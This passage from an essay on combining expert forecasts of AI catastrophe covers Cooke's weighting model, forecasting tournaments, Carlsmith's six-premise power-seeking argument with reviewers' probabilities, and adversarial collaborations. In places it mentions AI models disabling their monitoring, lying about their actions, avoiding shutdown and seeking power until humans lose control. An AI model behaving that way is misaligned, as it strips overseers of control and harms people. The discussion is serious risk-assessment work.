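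Murray and colleagues have developed the method mainly on cyberattacks, but they hope to extend it to loss of control over AI. Misalignment would be harder to model this way. Insurers and police forces have records of cyberattacks from before attackers used AI, so experts have a baseline to adjust. Takeovers by misaligned AI have no such baseline, so experts would have to estimate every quantity from theory, and the 2023 participants disagreed about most of the theory.

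## Cooke's classical model and the lack of test questions

A Delphi study counts every expert's answer equally, even though some experts may have much better judgement than others. In 1988, Roger Cooke and two colleagues proposed a way to measure the difference. In Cooke's classical model, experts answer both target questions, which the organisers care about, and seed questions from the same field, whose answers the organisers know or will soon know. The better an expert does on the seed questions, the more their answers to the target questions count. For AI risk, the difficulty is finding seed questions that test judgement about misalignment.

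### How the scoring works

For each question, experts give three numbers: a value they think the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, a median, and a value they think it has a 5% chance of exceeding. An expert asked what the best AI model will score on a mathematics test next year might say 20, 50 and 80. These numbers divide the possible answers into four intervals, to which the expert has given probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%.

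If those probabilities are right, the true answers to a long list of questions should fall into the four intervals in about those proportions. Suppose there are N seed questions. Call the expert's four probabilities p1 to p4, and call the fractions of true answers that fell into each interval s1 to s4. The organisers first calculate:

T = 2N × [s1 × ln(s1/p1) + s2 × ln(s2/p2) + s3 × ln(s3/p3) + s4 × ln(s4/p4)]

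An empty interval adds nothing. The part in brackets is the same measure of distance that the 2023 study used to rank cruxes, with four outcomes instead of two. T is zero if the fit is perfect, and it grows as the fit gets worse. For a perfectly calibrated expert answering many independent questions, T follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom, a standard curve for this kind of test. So the organisers calculate:

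calibration score = probability that a chi-square variable with 3 degrees of freedom is at least T

This is roughly the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly through bad luck. (The model is "classical" because the calculation is borrowed from classical hypothesis testing.) Here are two imaginary experts with ten seed questions each:

| | Below the 5% value | 5% value to median | Median to 95% value | Above the 95% value | T | Calibration score |
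|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | | |
| Maria | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 2.1 | 0.55 |
| Tom | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 15.7 | 0.001 |

Maria's score is good, since the best possible result with ten questions (1, 4, 4 and 1) scores only 0.83. Tom's outer values enclosed four of the ten true answers, when they should have enclosed about nine.

Maria could have got the same counts by giving absurdly wide ranges, so the organisers also score information, which is how concentrated an expert's answers are. For each question they take the range from the lowest to the highest value that anyone gave, including the true answer, and extend it by 10% at each end. If r1 to r4 are the fractions of this range that the expert's four intervals cover, then:

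information = p1 × ln(p1/r1) + p2 × ln(p2/r2) + p3 × ln(p3/r3) + p4 × ln(p4/r4)

Suppose the extended range runs from 0 to 100. Maria's answers of 20, 50 and 80 score 0.23. Tom answers 45, 50 and 55, which scores 1.76. The organisers average these scores over all the seed questions and set the weights:

weight = calibration × information if calibration is at least α, and 0 otherwise

If Maria and Tom are always this precise, her product is about 0.125 and his is about 0.002, so she gets 98% of the weight even without a cutoff. Tom's information score is nearly eight times hers, but this hardly helps him because calibration scores vary far more than information scores. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) reports that in 33 panels, the best expert's calibration score was typically about 890,000 times the worst expert's.

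To choose the cutoff α, the organisers try different values, score each resulting combination on the seed questions as if it were another expert, and keep the value that gives the highest product of calibration and information. They then take a weighted average of the experts' probability distributions for each target question.

### Agreeing on a method

Cooke and Goossens (2008) argue in *TU Delft expert judgment data base* that experts come to agree through science itself, and that a procedure for combining their judgements can't replace it. The classical model is meant instead to produce what they call rational consensus, in which the group agrees on the method before knowing its result, and nobody has to adopt that result as their own belief. Anyone who rejects the result afterwards has to show that the method broke some requirement of good science.

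Cooke's model is attractive for a dispute in which months of argument barely moved anyone. A government could use it to get a single estimate from the concerned and sceptical groups of 2023 without persuading any of them. But the estimate would depend almost entirely on the weights. If we treat each group as one expert holding its final median, equal weights give about 10%. Putting 98% of the weight on the concerned group gives 19.6%, and putting the same weight on the sceptics gives 0.5%. Whichever group received less weight would have strong reason to look for faults in the seed questions.

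Such lopsided weights are common. In 15 of the 45 panels that Cooke and Goossens reviewed, a single expert received all the weight. They advise organisers to tell a worried client that an expert with zero weight doesn't have zero value, because the other experts have already contributed what that expert knows. That may be true of a panel of engineers who mostly share a theory. But if the only expert with any weight on an AI panel were a sceptic, nobody with weight would have contributed the concerned group's reasons for worry.

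### How well the weights have worked

The 45 panels covered subjects from crane accidents to volcanoes. The weighted combination beat a simple average of the experts in 44 of them, as measured by the product of calibration and information. It also beat the best single expert in 27. These results are less impressive than they sound because, as *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out, the comparison used the same score and the same questions that determine the weights.

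A fairer test would use the target questions, but organisers usually consult experts because nobody can observe those answers. Researchers have therefore set the weights using some of the seed questions and tested them on the rest. Robert Clemen, the first to try this, held back one question at a time and found that performance weights did better in 9 of 14 panels, which could easily be chance. Cooke objected that this test is biased against his method, and Colson and Cooke use the example of a coin to explain why.

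Suppose one expert gives heads an 80% chance, another gives it 20%, and the coin comes up heads five times and tails five times. The experts have done equally well, so they get equal weights, and their combined forecast is 50%. If we hold back one of the tails to test the combination, the other nine tosses favour the first expert by 4 to 1, and the combined forecast for heads rises to 68%. If we hold back a head instead, the forecast for heads falls to 32%. Once we have held back each toss in turn, the combination looks about a hundred times worse than the sensible 50% forecast it would have made with all the data.

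For 33 panels run between 2006 and 2015, Colson and Cooke instead set the weights with about 80% of each panel's seed questions and tested them on the rest, averaging over all the possible splits. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the panels, which would happen about one time in a thousand if the two were equally good. However, the typical combined score was 1.4 times that of equal weights on the held-out questions, compared with 3.4 times on the questions used to set the weights.

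The gain came from precision, since on the held-back questions the weighted combinations were about twice as informative as the simple averages, though somewhat less well calibrated. That trade-off might suit a client who wants narrow estimates of next year's rents, but it is less appealing for estimates of catastrophic risk, where the main danger is overconfidence.

Colson and Cooke were still using the method's own score, but a simpler measure also gives the method some support. They cite earlier work by Eggstaff and colleagues, who found that the weighted median was closer to the truth than the equally weighted one in 74% of held-out predictions. Performance weights had a larger advantage in panels whose best expert was well calibrated, but Colson and Cooke report in *Expert Elicitation* that fewer than a third of the individual experts in the 33 panels were statistically accurate.

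A more recent objection is that the chi-square test assumes the seed questions are independent, when organisers often ask about the same thing in several places or years. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, examines a panel in which eight of the 21 seed questions were about the number of terrorist attacks in 2016, each in a different region. A worldwide surge in terrorism could push all eight answers above what any reasonable person expected, and a well-calibrated expert would then get a very low calibration score because of a single surprise.

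In Calleo's simulations, a test that should reject 5% of calibrated experts rejected up to 68% of them. In three real panels, 18 to 21 seed questions were worth about 11 to 13 independent ones, though these figures vary considerably with the assumptions. Correcting for the dependence between questions changed some weights but didn't make any of the panels well calibrated. Related questions could also have made the method look better than it is in Colson and Cooke's tests, since an expert who happened to foresee a surge would do well both on the questions used to set the weights and on those used to test them.

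One of the 33 panels dealt with a problem that resembles AI risk in some ways. Ten experts assessed the future of the ice sheets, whose melting could raise sea levels by amounts nobody has seen in modern times. With 11 seed questions, the standard calculation gave all the weight to one expert, and the result scored 0.62, against 0.25 for equal weights. On held-back questions, performance weights scored about 12% worse than equal weights. This is only one panel and the difference is small, but it is a reason to be wary of trusting one person's forecast of an unprecedented change because of 11 answers about other things.

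### What a seed question needs

Cooke and Goossens think their method suits a fairly narrow class of problems. Nobody needs a panel to find the speed of light, because physicists have measured it, and no panel could determine "the proclivities of a god", because there are no experts. Between these are questions that nobody can settle directly but that have relevant measurements nearby. For example, researchers can't ethically poison people to find out how toxic a chemical is, but they have data on other species. (Pinker would presumably put the probability of extinction from AI closer to the god.)

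Almanac questions are unsuitable as seed questions because people's performance on general knowledge doesn't predict their performance in their own field. Questions on a subject close to the target can also fail. In a study of space debris, the seed questions asked how many particles had entered orbit in particular years between 1961 and 1986. The experts didn't know the yearly figures and assumed steady growth, but the numbers varied almost at random, so the answers revealed little about how well the experts understood debris.

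A Dutch study of flood defences did have suitable seed questions. The experts had to judge how far measured water levels would depart from a model's predictions. The seed questions covered water about 2 metres above the baseline, for which there were records, and the target questions covered water more than 3.5 metres above it. The 2019 study *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* shows that even an unprecedented event can have decent seed questions. Food prices had already risen and fallen for many other reasons, so the facilitator tested the experts on those past changes before asking what Brexit would do to prices.

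For misalignment, the nearest equivalent to the water at 2 metres would be questions about how current AI models behave under test. Organisers could ask experts in what share of trials a company's next model will try to disable its monitoring, or lie about what it has done. Experts are genuinely uncertain about the answers, and evaluators can measure them within months.

Engineers who disagree about floods will still accept that water at 3.5 metres obeys the same physics as water at 2 metres. But much of the disagreement about AI risk is over whether a superintelligent system would behave like today's models. Someone who thinks, like Stella in the 2023 study, that good behaviour in training may not last could do badly on questions about current models without having any reason to worry less about later ones. LeCun, who thinks the agents in recent incidents did what people had asked, could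 predict the rate of such incidents perfectly and still deny that they have anything to do with a takeover.

A technical problem would remain even if everyone accepted the questions. Suppose the target question is how many people misaligned AI will kill by 2100. A sceptic who gives a disaster a 0.1% chance and a moderately worried person who gives it 4% would both place it above their 95% value. All three of their numbers could be identical, so the usual format could miss their disagreement. Cooke's model has another format, in which experts sort events into probability bins, but the bins typically run from 10% to 90%, and both people would choose the lowest.

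Finer bins would help organisers record the disagreement but not judge who is right. One forecaster might give a 0.1% chance to each of 100 independent events, while another gives 1% to each. If none of them happens, that result is about 90% likely under the first forecast and 37% likely under the second, a likelihood ratio of only 2.5. Organisers would need several hundred such questions to tell the two forecasters apart with any confidence. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) reports Clemen's suggestion that ordinary panels probably need more than ten questions.

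### The 2022 tournament as a trial

The organisers of the 2022 tournament didn't use Cooke's weights, but they asked many short-term questions, 38 of which had answers by mid-2025. Those 38 are the best available test of what seed questions might show about people with different views of AI risk.

The Forecasting Research Institute found that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by 0.18 standard deviations, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. But the typical individual forecaster didn't beat either of two mechanical rules, predicting no change or extending the current trend. This was partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events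 that didn't happen, which gave insightful forecasters little opportunity to do better.

Both groups expected AI to progress much more slowly than it did. The table shows the probabilities they gave to the actual results on three tests of language models and in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students.

| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
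|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts' median date for the gold medal was 2030 and the superforecasters' was 2035. AI systems reached that level in July 2025.

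All four outcomes depended on how fast language models improved, so anyone who underestimated that would have got all four wrong. If they count as a single surprise, the evidence favours the experts by about 3 to 1. Multiplying the ratios between the two columns would give about 65 to 1, but that is valid only if the outcomes were independent. This is a severe case of Calleo's problem, and adding more benchmarks would be of limited help. Calleo calculates that if the surprises on every pair of questions have a correlation of at least 0.25, even an unlimited number of questions is worth no more than about 15 independent ones.

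The choice of subject also affects who looks competent. On climate technology, the experts were further off than the superforecasters. Their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram, the superforecasters' was $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. These were different experts from the ones who forecast AI, so their mistake doesn't count against the AI specialists. But it suggests that specialists may be too optimistic about technology in their field, and that AI specialists did better partly because optimistic forecasts about AI turned out to be more accurate.

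The most important result for the dispute about catastrophe is that short-range accuracy didn't correlate with long-range views. When the institute divided participants into four groups by accuracy, the more accurate groups didn't consistently give higher or lower estimates of existential risk. Performance weights based on the short-range questions would therefore have favoured neither the worried nor the unworried, except by luck, and the weighted answer would have been close to the unweighted one.

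This may change as more questions resolve. One of those due in 2030 is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then affirm that artificial general intelligence exists. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%, but it is another question about capabilities.

### Who has predicted AI progress best?

Forecasts made since 2022 show a clearer pattern. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who sits on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, while AI experts underestimated it less. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and developments they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months.

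Todd's forecasts were among the more aggressive on the panel, but several were still far too slow. In August 2025 Todd expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. AI scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters thought OpenAI and Anthropic would together be earning at a rate of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but they passed $100 billion in July. The largest miss was in pure mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve an open problem comparable to the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. AI appears to have solved one of those problems in September 2026.

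Todd's exercise is less formal than the institute's because he chose which forecasts to examine and graded some of his own, but the direction of the errors is hard to dispute. If an organiser used these as seed questions, company leaders, including Amodei with his estimate of 25%, would probably receive the most weight and superforecasters the least. The combined estimate of catastrophe might then rise well above what a panel of superforecasters would give.

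There are good reasons to hesitate before doing that. Company leaders see models before the public does and decide how much to spend on the next ones, so their forecasts of capabilities are partly reports of their own plans. They have no such inside knowledge of the goals that a system far cleverer than people would have.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives less support to the idea that people with the shortest timelines are the best forecasters. Among the 421 people it scored, those who expected human-level AI by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected it later. Most respondents were fairly junior and worried about AI, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction. The group's median forecasts for five benchmarks were mostly close. For example, the median forecast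 for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%.

### From capabilities to misalignment

Skill at predicting capabilities is relevant because someone who has been badly wrong about the speed of progress should be less confident in any forecast that depends on it. The panel's median expert thought an AI catastrophe by 2100 was five times as likely if progress to 2030 is rapid as if it is slow. For a forecaster with those two estimates, changing their view of the speed of progress could change their overall estimate of the risk by at most a factor of five. The groups in the 2023 study differed by a factor of over a hundred, even though both expected AI to outperform people at nearly all cognitive work by 2100.

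Even within AI, people who predict one thing well may predict another badly. Epoch AI's forecasters predicted benchmark results well but expected the combined revenue of three leading companies to be about half what it was. They also expected 2% of Americans to name computers and advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but the actual figure was about 0.6%. Both errors were about how the world would react to AI over a single year, whereas the argument about catastrophe depends on how it will react over decades to systems that don't exist yet.

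One question in the survey came close to misalignment: whether OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk from model autonomy, which covers abilities such as improving itself and avoiding being shut down. The forecasters gave this a 65% chance, and OpenAI did raise the rating. A sceptic could have predicted it just as confidently, because the rating describes what a model can do, and the sceptics in 2023 mostly doubted that a capable system would want to harm anyone.

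Marcus's record tests how far people believe that forecasting skill transfers from one question to another. Todd recounts that in July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, predicted the coming advances in mathematics, and Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". Marcus was wrong, and it is reasonable to trust his next prediction about mathematics less. But his case against extinction is that nobody has explained how machines, however intelligent, would kill every human, and an AI that proves theorems doesn't supply that explanation. People who already think a sufficiently intelligent AI would find a way to do it will consider the theorems highly relevant, so judging whether his error matters here leads back to the original disagreement.

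Cooke and Goossens advise organisers who can't find seed questions relevant to the target to give up on rational consensus and aim for something more modest. They can take a census, which records the range of opinion among experts, as most surveys of AI risk do. Or they can seek what Cooke and Goossens call a political consensus, with equal numbers from each camp and equal weight for everyone. For the 2023 study, that would mean averaging all 22 participants' final forecasts of existential catastrophe. The result is about 12%, slightly more than the 10% from averaging the two groups' medians, and it depends on the organisers' decision to invite 11 people from each side.

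## Carlsmith's six-step argument and its reviewers

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then working at Open Philanthropy, divided the case for catastrophe through misaligned AI into six premises and gave a probability for each. Open Philanthropy then asked other people to review the draft and give their own probabilities. Comparing these shows where people disagree, which averaging their forecasts would hide. Carlsmith's premises are only about misalignment, whereas the main questions in 2022 and 2023 covered AI catastrophes of any kind.

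### The six premises

The argument concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they understand what they could do with more power over people and the world. Carlsmith calls them APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware.

| Short name | Premise (by 2070) | Probability | Running product |
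|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival | It will be possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives | There will be strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Difficulty | It will be much harder to build ones that don't seek power in unintended ways than ones that do but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| Damage | Some deployed systems will seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage in total | 65% | 13.5% |
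| Disempowerment | This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe | That loss of power will be an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Each probability after the first assumes that all the earlier premises are true. An existential catastrophe here is an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures humanity could realistically have, so people might live through one.

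Carlsmith was least sure about the middle of the argument. He thought developers might remove most power-seeking by training hard against it, and that ordinary testing would expose many problems before deployment. But he expected less careful developers to deploy risky systems and put pressure on the others to follow. He gave the fifth premise only 40% because a trillion dollars of damage, about six Hurricane Katrinas, is far short of humanity losing control.

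Carlsmith's overall estimate was tentative. Low and high guesses for the premises gave results from about 1% to 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10%, depending partly on his mood. In May 2022 he raised it to more than 10% but did not publish new figures for the individual premises.

### What the reviewers answered

Carlsmith began posting the reviews in December 2021 in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, and 12 are now public. The reviewers include philosophers, AI safety researchers and forecasters. In 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment put nearly the same questions to 21 superforecasters. The last row shows their combined answers.

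| Reviewer | Arrival | Incentives | Difficulty | Damage | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soares | 85% | 100% | 90% | 95% | 95% | 100% | over 77% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% |
| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% |
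| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | no answer | 2% |
| Anonymous 1 | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Anonymous 2 | over 99% | 50% | no answer | over 80% | far below 1% | far below 0.1% | below 0.001% |
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |
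| Superforecasters | 80% | 90% | 58% | 25% | 5% | 40% | 1% |

(Soares's six figures are rough guesses that multiply to 69%. His overall figure comes from a shorter version of the argument.)

The highest total is nearly four million times the lowest. But the most useful comparison may be between two reviewers with the same total. Wallace and the first anonymous reviewer, a software engineer on an AI research team, both said 2%. Wallace doubted that APS systems would arrive by 2070 but thought that misaligned ones would very probably do great damage. The engineer was almost sure they would arrive, and expected early warnings and corrections to prevent the damage. If both became certain that such systems had arrived and kept their other answers, Wallace would go to about 17% and the engineer to about 2.5%. (They might not keep them, since an early arrival leaves less time to prepare.)

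To find which premises matter most across the whole group, we can take logarithms, which turn the product into a sum:

log P = log p1 + log p2 + log p3 + log p4 + log p5 + log p6

Here P is a reviewer's product and p1 to p6 are the six probabilities. The spread in log P then divides exactly among the premises:

share of premise i = covariance(log pi, log P) / variance(log P)

The covariance is large if reviewers' probabilities for a premise vary a lot and those who give it a high probability also tend to have a high product. Ten reviewers gave all six probabilities, and Thorstad's are so much lower than the rest that the calculation is worth doing with and without them.

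| Premise | Share, ten reviewers | Share without Thorstad |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival | 1% | 19% |
| Incentives | 9% | 4% |
| Difficulty | 46% | 24% |
| Damage | 7% | 18% |
| Disempowerment | 36% | 24% |
| Catastrophe | 0.5% | 10% |

Difficulty and disempowerment contribute most to the spread whether or not Thorstad is included. Together they account for about four-fifths of it with him and a little under half without him, in which case arrival and damage are not far behind. Apart from Thorstad, a very confident sceptic, the reviewers had no single crux. They disagreed somewhat about nearly every step, and the disagreements mostly pointed in the same direction.

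Differences like these add up quickly. Lifland, a forecaster, and Aschenbrenner, who later worked on alignment at OpenAI, are 58-fold apart:

| Premise | Lifland | Aschenbrenner | Ratio | Log (base 10) of ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival | 65% | 25% | 2.6 | 0.415 |
| Incentives | 90% | 80% | 1.1 | 0.051 |
| Difficulty | 75% | 40% | 1.9 | 0.273 |
| Damage | 90% | 65% | 1.4 | 0.141 |
| Disempowerment | 80% | 20% | 4.0 | 0.602 |
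| Catastrophe | 95% | 50% | 1.9 | 0.279 |
| Product | 30% | 0.52% | 58 | 1.761 |

The typical ratio is just under two, an ordinary difference of opinion about a technology nobody has built, but six twofold differences multiply to a 64-fold one. The largest difference is over disempowerment. Aschenbrenner thought people could correct misbehaving systems fairly easily because there would be many rival developers, good computer security and other AI to help. Even if he were proved wrong about that, the two overall estimates would still differ about 14-fold.

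The superforecasters' disagreement with Carlsmith is much easier to locate, because it is mostly about the last three premises. They thought the first three were jointly about twice as likely as he did (42% against 21%), and the last three about a fiftieth as likely (0.5% against 25%). In the 2022 tournament, too, the two sides had roughly agreed about what AI would be able to do and disagreed about the consequences. Part of the disagreement goes beyond forecasting, to whether permanent rule by AI systems would be a catastrophe. The answer depends on one's values and on what the systems would do with their power, and Carlsmith saw little reason to defer to forecasters on it.

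Some of the spread probably comes from the wording, which let reviewers judge the same premise with different events in mind. The questionnaire, *Alignment report reviewer questions*, asked for rough probabilities of "imprecisely operationalized claims". Soares used his own idea of a dangerous system instead of Carlsmith's, and one superforecaster gave two sets of answers for two readings of "strategic awareness".

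The exercise also had no procedure for bringing participants closer to agreement. The original reviewers wrote separately and Carlsmith replied to many of their comments, but he published no second round of answers. The superforecasters discussed the questions with one another before a final update, and their estimates ended up well below his. He moved towards them a little and became somewhat more sceptical of his own reasoning, but their written arguments hadn't persuaded him, and he wasn't sure how far to trust their forecasting record as a guide to such distant questions.

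### Do six steps push the answer down?

Soares works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group known for its pessimism about AI, and thought the six-step format was partly responsible for Carlsmith's 5% estimate. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Soares accuses Carlsmith of the "multi-stage fallacy", in which people give each step a probability near 50% because they like to look reasonably uncertain. At 50% each, six steps multiply to 1.6% and three to 12.5%, whatever the subject. The standard example is the statistician Nate Silver, who in 2015 listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination, gave him even chances at each, and arrived at about 2%.

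The error is to estimate each step's probability without assuming that the earlier steps have happened. Suppose society is equally likely to be careless or careful about AI. Each of six steps towards disaster has a 90% chance in a careless society and a 10% chance in a careful one. Before anything happens, each step looks 50% likely, and multiplying the six probabilities gives a 1.6% chance of disaster. But if the first step happens, society is probably careless, so the second step becomes 82% likely, and the later ones become likelier still. The correct probability of disaster is about 27%.

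Critics also complain that the six steps leave out other routes to disaster, such as someone deploying a dangerous system by accident or building one out of curiosity, without a strong incentive. Carlsmith accepts that multiplying the six probabilities therefore gives a lower bound, but he would add only a percentage point or two. Lifland, whose probabilities for the premises multiply to 30%, put the risk of any existential catastrophe from AI at 35% to 40%.

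Sceptics have the opposite worry, that a vivid sequence of events makes each step seem likelier than it is. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off relations the following year. They asked another group about a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by a break in relations. The second group gave the higher probability, although its event was a special case of the first group's. Carlsmith shares some of this doubt. The whole picture strikes him as "a very specific way things could go", and he thinks such pictures of the future are usually wrong. He also points out that when an argument has few premises, people can overlook steps they would count in a longer one.

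Carlsmith replied to Soares that the right number of steps depends on the argument. If someone predicts that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning, you should multiply the probabilities of the steps. If one hidden factor drives several steps, you should make that factor a premise. Carlsmith thinks the speed of AI progress, the difficulty of alignment and the competence of governments are largely separate facts about the world, so knowing one may not help much in predicting the others. He conceded that a trillion dollars of damage and total disempowerment might be more closely linked than his numbers implied.

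Carlsmith also tried a version with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. A forecaster who gave every step even odds would have reached a total eight times higher with three steps than with six. Carlsmith's matching totals are only partly reassuring, because he deliberately kept his numbers consistent and was by then used to thinking in six steps. Soares's totals were 77% with three steps and 69% with six, so the longer format lowered his answer slightly even though he was watching for that effect.

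Soares's more basic objection is that Carlsmith treated survival as the default, a choice that also divided the groups in the 2023 exchange. In Soares's illustration, survival requires at least 20 years to prepare (50% likely), a fairly easy technical problem (75%) and a competent research community (60%), which together give a 22.5% chance. Carlsmith answered that people might survive without meeting all three conditions.

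Good Judgment's study offers a partial test of the bias Soares described. The superforecasters' overall estimate was 1%, but their median answers to the six premises multiply to only 0.2%. The bias could explain this gap, but multiplying medians can itself give too low a figure. If three people answer 10%, 10% and 90% on one step and 90%, 10% and 10% on the next, the medians multiply to 1%, although the median of the three people's own products is 9%. Most of the original reviewers gave totals close to the product of their premises. The clear exceptions are Soares and Kokotajlo, whose own premises multiply to 44% against his total of 65%. Both had raised the multi-stage problem, so they may have been correcting for a bias they already believed in. A proper test would randomly assign people to estimate either the six steps or the total.

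Later writers have mostly reused the premises without testing whether splitting the question into steps distorts the answer. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* turns the premises into an interactive model, partly to help people on different sides communicate. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) matches its own claims to the premises and adds another, that some systems will know whether they are in training or deployment.

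### Estimates since then

Carlsmith has stayed worried. In *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), he writes that the danger had long seemed unreal to him even when he accepted the argument, and that he now gives this sceptical gut feeling less weight. In November 2025 he left Open Philanthropy for Anthropic to help design the character of its model, Claude. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he gave a double-digit percentage chance that the technology such companies are building will destroy humanity's whole future. This isn't necessarily higher than his 2022 estimate of "more than 10%", which covered only the years to 2070, while the new figure has no deadline.

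He did say that he had become more pessimistic, because of his own attempt to write down the best available plan for aligning superintelligent AI and not because a reviewer had persuaded him. The plan amounted to getting lucky or having weaker AI systems solve the problem quickly, while people struggled to check their work and companies and governments raced each other.

None of the reviewers appears to have published new answers to the six questions in 2025 or 2026. Thorstad, who gave the lowest estimate, had asked in his review for a better argument that AI systems with many different goals would seek power. His later paper, *What power seeking theorems do not show*, raises five challenges to the mathematical results that people cite for that claim. These challenges bear most directly on the premise he had given a one-in-a-thousand chance of being true.

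## Adversarial collaborations between named opponents

Carlsmith and his reviewers could compare their probabilities step by step, but they had no experiment to show whose were better. Psychologists who disagree can often run such an experiment together. In an adversarial collaboration, they design it jointly and say beforehand what each of them expects. This has settled a well-known dispute about money and happiness, though other collaborations have been less conclusive. Opponents on AI risk have so far had some long conversations, made one small bet and listed things they agree on.

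### How the method works

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman promoted adversarial collaboration as an alternative to the usual exchange of critical articles, in which each author replies to the last and nobody concedes much. Barbara Mellers, Ralph Hertwig and Kahneman published a protocol in 2001, and Mellers, Cory Clark and Philip Tetlock have since developed the method at the University of Pennsylvania. The details vary, but a full version has four parts:

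1. Each side restates the other's position in terms the other accepts as fair.
2. The two sides design a test that both consider a good one.
3. Each side records its predictions before seeing the results, and says which results would change its mind.
4. A neutral arbiter keeps the work moving, and often collects or analyses the data.

Before they see the result, researchers following the protocol try to think of reasons why the experiment might not test their theory, because they can nearly always think of one afterwards.

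### Income and consciousness

In 2010 Kahneman and the economist Angus Deaton reported that Americans' day-to-day happiness rose with income only up to about $75,000 a year. In 2021 Matthew Killingsworth, using a phone app that asked 33,391 employed adults at random moments how they felt, found that happiness rose with income across the whole range of incomes he studied. Killingsworth and Kahneman then worked together to explain the conflicting results, with Mellers as arbiter, and published a joint answer in 2023.

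Kahneman and Killingsworth reanalyzed Killingsworth's data to test a hypothesis that would make them both partly right, that the plateau exists only among unhappy people. Among roughly the least happy fifth, happiness rose with income up to about $100,000 and then leveled off. Among everyone else it kept rising, and among the happiest 30% or so it rose faster above $100,000 than below. The 2010 study missed this pattern because it relied on simple yes-or-no questions about the previous day. Most people gave the cheerful answers, so the results could show misery falling at higher incomes but hardly any increase in happiness.

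Kahneman and Killingsworth disagreed about the shape of a curve, and both trusted the same large dataset to show it. It also helped that each could keep part of his original finding.

In 2025 the Cogitate Consortium published a test of two theories of consciousness in *Nature*. According to global neuronal workspace theory, people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts information about it widely, with the prefrontal cortex playing a large part. According to integrated information theory, consciousness depends on how strongly the parts of a network affect one another, and it arises mainly towards the back of the brain. Leading proponents of both theories agreed on where their predictions conflicted, and researchers committed to neither theory ran the experiments. They showed 256 people faces, objects and letters for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds while recording brain activity with scanners,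 magnetic sensors or implanted electrodes.

Integrated information theory predicted that areas at the back of the brain would stay synchronised for as long as the person saw the image, but the researchers didn't find this. Workspace theory predicted a burst of prefrontal activity when the image appeared and another when it vanished. The second burst was mostly missing, and the prefrontal cortex carried less detail about the image than the theory suggested. Both theories also made some correct predictions.

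The proponents kept their theories. Deriving a prediction about synchronised brain areas from a theory of consciousness requires several further assumptions, for example about what the instruments can detect. A proponent whose prediction fails can give up one of these assumptions and keep the theory. The collaboration could commit both sides to predictions, but not to abandoning a theory if the predictions failed.

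### Agreeing on the numbers

Political psychologists have argued for decades about whether conservatives think more rigidly than liberals. *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right* (Bowes, Clark and colleagues, 2025) brought together people who had published in support of three answers: that conservatives are more rigid, that neither side is, and that extremists on both sides are.

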